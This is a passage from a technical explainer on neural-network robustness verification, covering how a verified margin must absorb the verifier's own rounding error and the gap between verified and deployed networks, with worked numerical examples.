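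The margin must cover the sum of all the allowances. A bound on the effect of quantisation or fine-tuning usually assumes that both networks run in exact arithmetic, so a copy that runs in float32 needs a second allowance for rounding. Jia and Rinard suggest quantising the computation coarsely enough to avoid this second allowance. If the exact results can take only widely spaced values, rounding to the nearest such value removes the numerical error.

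### Errors in the verifier's own arithmetic

So far η has covered only the difference between two networks. The verifier also rounds, so the lower bound it reports may be slightly above f*. If that error is at most ρ, the deployed network's worst-case value is at least

l − ρ − η.

Jia and Rinard chose an allowance of 3 × 10^−6 for numerical error in MIPVerify by experiment, so a margin of 10^−7 reported by the same tool would not establish the sign of f*. Solver tolerances can distort E-Globe's upper bounds, and they affect lower bounds too. If a solver violates a constraint by 10^−6 at a unit whose output reaches f with a total weight of 1,000, f can move by 0.001. A single rerun of the network can correct an upper bound but not a lower one.

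Several methods limit ρ. A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its intervals always contain the exact ones. Tobler and colleagues used exact fractions, which removes the error but makes spectral norms very slow to compute. Murray computes the norms in float64 and adds a bound on the rounding error. That took 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with tens of hours in exact fractions, and the results agreed to within 3.5 parts in 100 billion per layer. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* derives a limit on the error in both output bounds when they are computed with a fixed number of digits. The user can subtract that limit from the reported lower bound.

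Many popular tools include no such correction. Murray lists α-β-CROWN and Marabou among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. Without separate estimates of ρ and η, a margin from one of these tools guarantees nothing about a deployed network. These errors also limit how small a tolerance is worth using. If η is 0.01, narrowing the gap from 10^−4 to 10^−8 adds almost nothing to what the margin can cover.

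### Where the allowance runs out

η has to hold at every input in C, and testing cannot establish that. The compressed copy of the four-unit network agrees exactly with the original for every x up to 0, so a test on that half of C would suggest that η is zero. Guessing a generous allowance is not much better. Jia and Rinard consider verifying a network at a radius of 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, or requiring a minimum score, and warn that neither gives a guarantee without a proved bound on the error.

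A proved η may be too large to use, as it is for many of the CIFAR-10 images. The deployed network may well be safe in these cases, but the margin is not enough to prove it. Tightening the lower bound l helps only until it reaches f*, and after that only a better estimate of η can help.

A small η cannot cover every mistake. George and colleagues warn that exporting a network to a verifier's file format can change how the network pads images or lose part of its control flow, so that the verifier proves a property of a different network. Their framework, TorchLean, uses one definition of the network for both running and verifying it, but the proof does not cover the fast GPU routines that TorchLean calls.

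The rule also covers only inputs in C. The Lipschitz conversion can use the margin to extend the guarantee a little beyond C, but any part of the margin reserved for rounding error or model changes cannot also be used for this extension. With l = 0.2 and L = 1.5, the guarantee for the original network extends 0.133 beyond C. An allowance of η = 0.1 halves this distance to 0.067, provided that η also holds over the added region.
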